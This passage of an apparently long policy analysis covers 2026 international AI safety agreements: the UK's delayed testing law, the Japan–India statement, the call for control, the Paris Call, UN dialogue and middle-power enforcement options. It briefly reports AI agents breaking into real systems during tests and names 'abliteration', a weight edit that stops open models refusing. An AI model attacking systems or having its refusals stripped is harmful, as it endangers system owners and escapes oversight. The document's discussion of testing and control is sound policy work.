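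There is no comparable evidence against the Technology Prosperity Deal itself. The bill was already late when the two governments signed the deal. The known American trade demands did not mention frontier testing but covered subjects such as food standards and Britain's digital services tax, which the UK had refused to drop, according to Pinsent Masons. When a peer asked Narayan in February 2026 whether the deal was tying Britain to Washington, he called the United States "a very key ally" and listed the other governments he had been meeting.

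The evidence therefore favours the view that domestic causes, with some deference to Washington, explain much of the delay in 2025, and that dependence on American models was the main reason for refusing a testing law by the end of 2026. Ministers may find it convenient to blame foreigners for not doing something they did not want to do anyway. Narayan, Burnham and Reynolds gave three different reasons within about ten weeks, which suggests that they had reached the conclusion before they had an argument for it.

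It is unclear whether Reynolds is right about the danger. Smith cites a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. The EU has the strictest AI law in the world, yet its share was only slightly higher than that of the UK, which had no such law. These figures count every release equally, but losing one model like Mythos might matter more to a government than losing ten ordinary ones. They also mostly reflect companies' decisions, whereas Reynolds may have been thinking of retaliation by the White House.

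But the lack of a frontier AI law did not protect Britain in June or September 2026, when the White House made decisions about access for its own reasons. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. If ministers ever use the cyber bill's powers on an American developer, the result could test both claims on a small scale.

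## Safety agreements among middle powers outside the American framework

The British government wants to wait for common international principles before it legislates, which assumes that other countries will agree on some. The American partnerships contain few such principles, so governments have looked for them elsewhere. During 2026 several groups of countries produced texts on AI safety that the United States neither drafted nor signed. Most deal with dangerous AI systems more directly than the American agreements do, but none has legal force.

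### The Japan–India statement

In 2026 the prime ministers of Japan and India, Takaichi Sanae and Narendra Modi, issued the *Japan–India Joint Statement on cooperation in the field of artificial intelligence* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan), which has a section on governance, safety and cybersecurity. The leaders call for cooperation on model evaluation, capability assessment and benchmarks. They also use the words "risk" and "harm", which do not appear in the Pax Silica Declaration that both governments have signed. Japan and India evidently still write about safety when the United States is not a party.

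In their most pointed passage, on access, the leaders observed that frontier models' cyber abilities can help both defenders and attackers. They said that arrangements for testing and releasing such models should be "attentive to the legitimate cyber-defense needs of responsible partners". Given both countries' efforts to get Mythos Preview, this reads like a request to Washington and Anthropic, though the leaders named neither. They also accepted "controlled release", the idea that some models should not go to everyone at once.

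The leaders of Japan and India reaffirmed the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 initiative that produced the 2023 code of conduct for AI developers. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the G7 leaders, including President Trump, had left the process out of their own texts at Évian in June 2026. Japan is therefore working with India to help sustain a safety norm that it could not get, or did not seek, in the G7 texts.

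The practical commitments on safety are limited. The leaders "encouraged" institutions to explore cooperation through the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and benchmarks announced at the New Delhi summit. They planned no joint test and did not mention incident reporting. They set a more specific goal for workers, to bring 500 skilled Indian AI professionals to Japan by 2030. Still, officials from the two countries now hold a regular dialogue on AI, with the first meeting in April 2026, and Japan has said it will host a future AI summit, where it could give testing more attention.

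### The September call for control

On 21 September 2026, after AI agents had broken into real systems during tests, the leaders of Finland and Norway published an appeal with others. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. (Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.)

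The leaders asked companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The testing provision is weaker than a legal requirement, because the leaders asked companies to include it in their own protocols and did not commit to legislation.

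The UAE was the only one of the six partners on the list. Its foreign minister endorsed mandatory testing in a Nordic initiative that the United States did not join. No known Emirati law or published American chip condition requires such testing. The UAE has adopted the norm in words, and it could act on it fairly easily. The government has enough influence over G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute to have both submit their largest models to outside testers without passing a law.

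### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted at the Élysée Palace on 9 November 2026, with about 50 people taking part by video. Companies signed it alongside governments, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains several promises that the American agreements lack:

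- a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control
- publication of test results that are not sensitive, in a standard format and a shared public repository
- disclosure by developers of what their models can do, their limitations and their known risks
- mechanisms for developers to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use
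- confidential channels through which employees can report serious risks without retaliation

Under the clause on outside testing, developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives one institute access to its models could argue that it complies. The signatories describe rapid alert systems for incidents as essential, but commit mainly to sharing information. They "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help.

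The Paris Call is voluntary and sets no deadlines or common limit on risk. The Seoul commitments are also voluntary, but in them companies promised to define an intolerable level of risk, and the White House accord led to a deadline for hiring auditors. The French safety group CeSIA said the Paris Call lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

Open models are a particular difficulty because a developer can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded. The signatories acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", a technique for altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests, but want to preserve the benefits of open models for research. Two of the signatories, Hugging Face and Mistral AI, depend on open models for much of their business.

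The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's list, published on 10 November, adds Japan, the UK and Sierra Leone. The Japanese company Sakana AI is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one, and neither government explains why.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta. Google's absence matters most for Britain, because the promises the UK endorsed do not cover Google DeepMind, the country's leading laboratory.

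### Which partners joined

The table uses the list of 21 September for the call for control and the Dutch list of 10 November for the Paris Call. Both texts remained open to new signatures, so other governments may have joined since.

| Partner | Japan–India statement | UN dialogue, July 2026 | Call for control, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 | China's AI organisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
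| UK | Not a party | Took part | No | Yes | No |
| Japan | Yes | Took part | No | Yes | No |
| India | Yes | Took part | No | No | No |
| UAE | Not a party | Took part | Yes | No | No |
| Saudi Arabia | Not a party | Took part | No | No | Unconfirmed |
| Qatar | Not a party | Took part | No | No | No |

Of these texts and forums, only the UN dialogue has attracted more than two of the six partners. Bahrain, which hosts the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet, signed both the September call and the Paris Call, so dependence on American protection does not explain the Saudi and Qatari absences very well. The UAE did not sign the Paris Call but joined dozens of countries in a French declaration on protecting children from AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026).

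The partnerships evidently leave governments free to sign non-binding safety texts. Japan and the UK signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States on 15 November, within a week of joining the Paris Call. The UAE also signed it, eight weeks after calling for mandatory testing. But this was a fairly easy test of their freedom, because neither safety text compels an American company to do anything. The British fear losing access to models over a binding law, and these governments have not yet tried to write one together.

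### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international forum on AI to include all 193 member states. The United States took part at a working level. Its speaker, the White House adviser Katie Strickland, emphasised adoption, economic growth and liberty.

Before the meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. So many governments would probably give safety only modest priority even without American influence.

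A 40-member scientific panel, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report in Geneva. It found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind. Bengio and Ressa chose not to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The panel has a three-year mandate, but the dialogue is due to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

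On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue it. The American government has already rejected global governance of AI, and oversight that did not reach American developers would miss most frontier AI development. Japan and India had welcomed the Geneva dialogue in their joint statement, which supporters of the appeal can build on.

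### The draft letter and China's organisation

In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity statement. According to the report, republished by TechCentral, the draft told governments to "choose deliberately". It described the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment incompatible with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Some of the addressees had never signed the declaration. An American official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways".

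The draft was undated, and whether the department sent it is unconfirmed. The department would not comment on what it called purportedly leaked documents, and China's embassy in Washington objected to the politicisation of technology. None of the six partners is known to have replied in public.

The American official had in mind a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping launched it a year later in Shanghai, its provisional headquarters. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed the founding agreement. At the same conference, Chinese officials published an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing power, open ecosystems and security governance. China's offer of cooperation also extends to evaluation, since a Chinese research academy had invited organisations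 worldwide earlier that month to pool their tests and benchmarks for AI models.

Xi promoted China's open models as an alternative to American influence, but access to Chinese models may not be dependable either. Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of the best ones.

Kazakhstan is the only country to have joined both the American and Chinese AI initiatives, according to RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side*. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the Shanghai conference that no country should remain only a consumer of AI. In late October, two months after the leak, RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* still described the government as wanting technology from both superpowers and a say in the rules.

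Brookings points out that the draft letter never names China, so its wording could also cover initiatives solely among middle powers. Read literally, the sentence applies to an initiative only if it duplicates Pax Silica and its expectations conflict with American ones. A network for testing models would duplicate very little, since Pax Silica has no testing programme. Japan and India's plan to assess weaknesses in AI supply chains together overlaps with Pax Silica, but it is hard to see a conflict. A joint frontier model, or a purchasing scheme that favoured suppliers outside the United States, could meet both conditions. However, American officials would decide what counts as a conflict, and some might object to the "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that the Paris signatories promised.

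About five weeks after the leak, Pax Silica members Australia, Germany, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UAE still joined the September call, which proposed a new international institution. The European Commission's president also joined. These members may have judged that the letter was aimed only at the Chinese organisation, or that Washington would not expel so many of them at once.

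### Brokers between the blocs

Tran's *Brokerage in the Black Box* argues that India, Singapore and South Korea can gain influence by certifying AI systems and mediating between the American and Chinese blocs. The sociologist Ronald Burt argued similarly in *Structural Holes* (1992) that a person who connects two otherwise separate groups learns from both and gains some control over what passes between them.

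Certification is especially valuable for AI because buyers cannot judge a model's safety themselves. Suppose a hospital group in Indonesia is choosing between an American model and a Chinese one, and does not fully trust either developer or either government. A laboratory in Singapore could test both models by a published method and certify any that passed. If enough hospitals insisted on the certificate, developers in both blocs would have a reason to submit their models. Singapore would then set a safety standard despite having no frontier developer of its own.

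Three recent agreements are reasonable evidence that middle powers can bring the United States and China together on AI safety. In 2025 Singapore hosted researchers from American and Chinese institutions who agreed on a list of priorities for AI safety research, known as the Singapore Consensus. India persuaded both governments to endorse the New Delhi Declaration. At the 2024 summit that South Korea co-hosted, the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed the same Frontier AI Safety Commitments as OpenAI and Anthropic.

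Certification is much less advanced. Singapore led joint tests of AI agents in 2025, but no state yet issues a frontier-model certificate that buyers in both blocs rely on. A certifier would also need access to closed models before release, and even UK AISI, which has much closer ties to American developers, temporarily lost some of its access in September.

Countries that act as brokers are also in a fragile position. South Korea helped to start the REAIM summits on military AI, but China endorsed only the first summit's text and the United States only the first two. The trading links that make a country useful as an intermediary can also raise suspicions of smuggling. Singapore helped to found Pax Silica but was still subject to the new chip licence requirement of November 2026.

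A state whose influence depends on good relations with both sides also has an incentive not to fail an important model from either. Brokers therefore seem more likely to spread common test methods than strict limits on what developers may release.

### What a coalition could enforce

Leicht objects to most of these efforts on the grounds that countries without frontier developers cannot make American or Chinese companies comply. The Paris Call partly avoids this problem because OpenAI and Anthropic signed it themselves. But the governments have no agreed way to respond if a signatory breaks its commitments, or to influence Google, Meta and the Chinese developers. They do have four possible sources of pressure, some of which would be much more useful for safety than others.

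The EU's AI Act shows that a large market can bring American developers under binding rules. The UK or Japan would have less influence alone. If both recognised the same test as the EU, a developer could pass it once for all three markets, and would lose many more customers by refusing it. Reynolds's worry about losing frontier models would still apply, but Washington would find it harder to single out one country.

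**Chip-making inputs.** Two of the Paris signatories, the Netherlands and Japan, supply important inputs for chip-making. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan supplies many of the materials and other tools. In 2023, after American pressure, both governments restricted exports of chip-making equipment to China. Withholding these supplies to enforce a safety test would be a clumsy way to punish one software company, because it would also hurt everyone else who needs chips from the same factories, including Dutch and Japanese hospitals. Brookings advises against using the supplies to apply pressure, and sees mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on all sides. The supplies are more useful as protection against an American cut-off than as a way to enforce testing.

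Developers want testing expertise, as Anthropic's use of British findings shows, so it can change their conduct without a law or a threat. If the Paris signatories publish their results in a common format, Japan could use British findings and fill some of the gaps when one institute loses access. But developers grant access voluntarily, as the September dispute showed. Experts at a meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues broadly agreed that independent evaluators were needed beyond the government institutes, but private testers would depend on the same companies for access.

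Brookings proposes joint purchasing for industrial reasons, but it may also be the most practical option for safety, because a government can usually set conditions on what it buys without regulating the whole market. Contracts could ask for published test results and require suppliers to report serious incidents within a set number of hours. A company that refused could still sell to everyone else, so the conditions would be easier to defend against a charge of discrimination. The Paris Call has no clause on public purchasing, so governments would have to negotiate one.

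They would also have to be willing to go without a better product if its developer refused the test. That would be hardest with the most important models, such as those that find flaws in a country's own networks. Purchasing rules also take effect only when a company wants to sell something. The agents that attacked real systems in 2026 did so during tests, and no buyer's contract would have covered a model that its developer was still training or using only internally.
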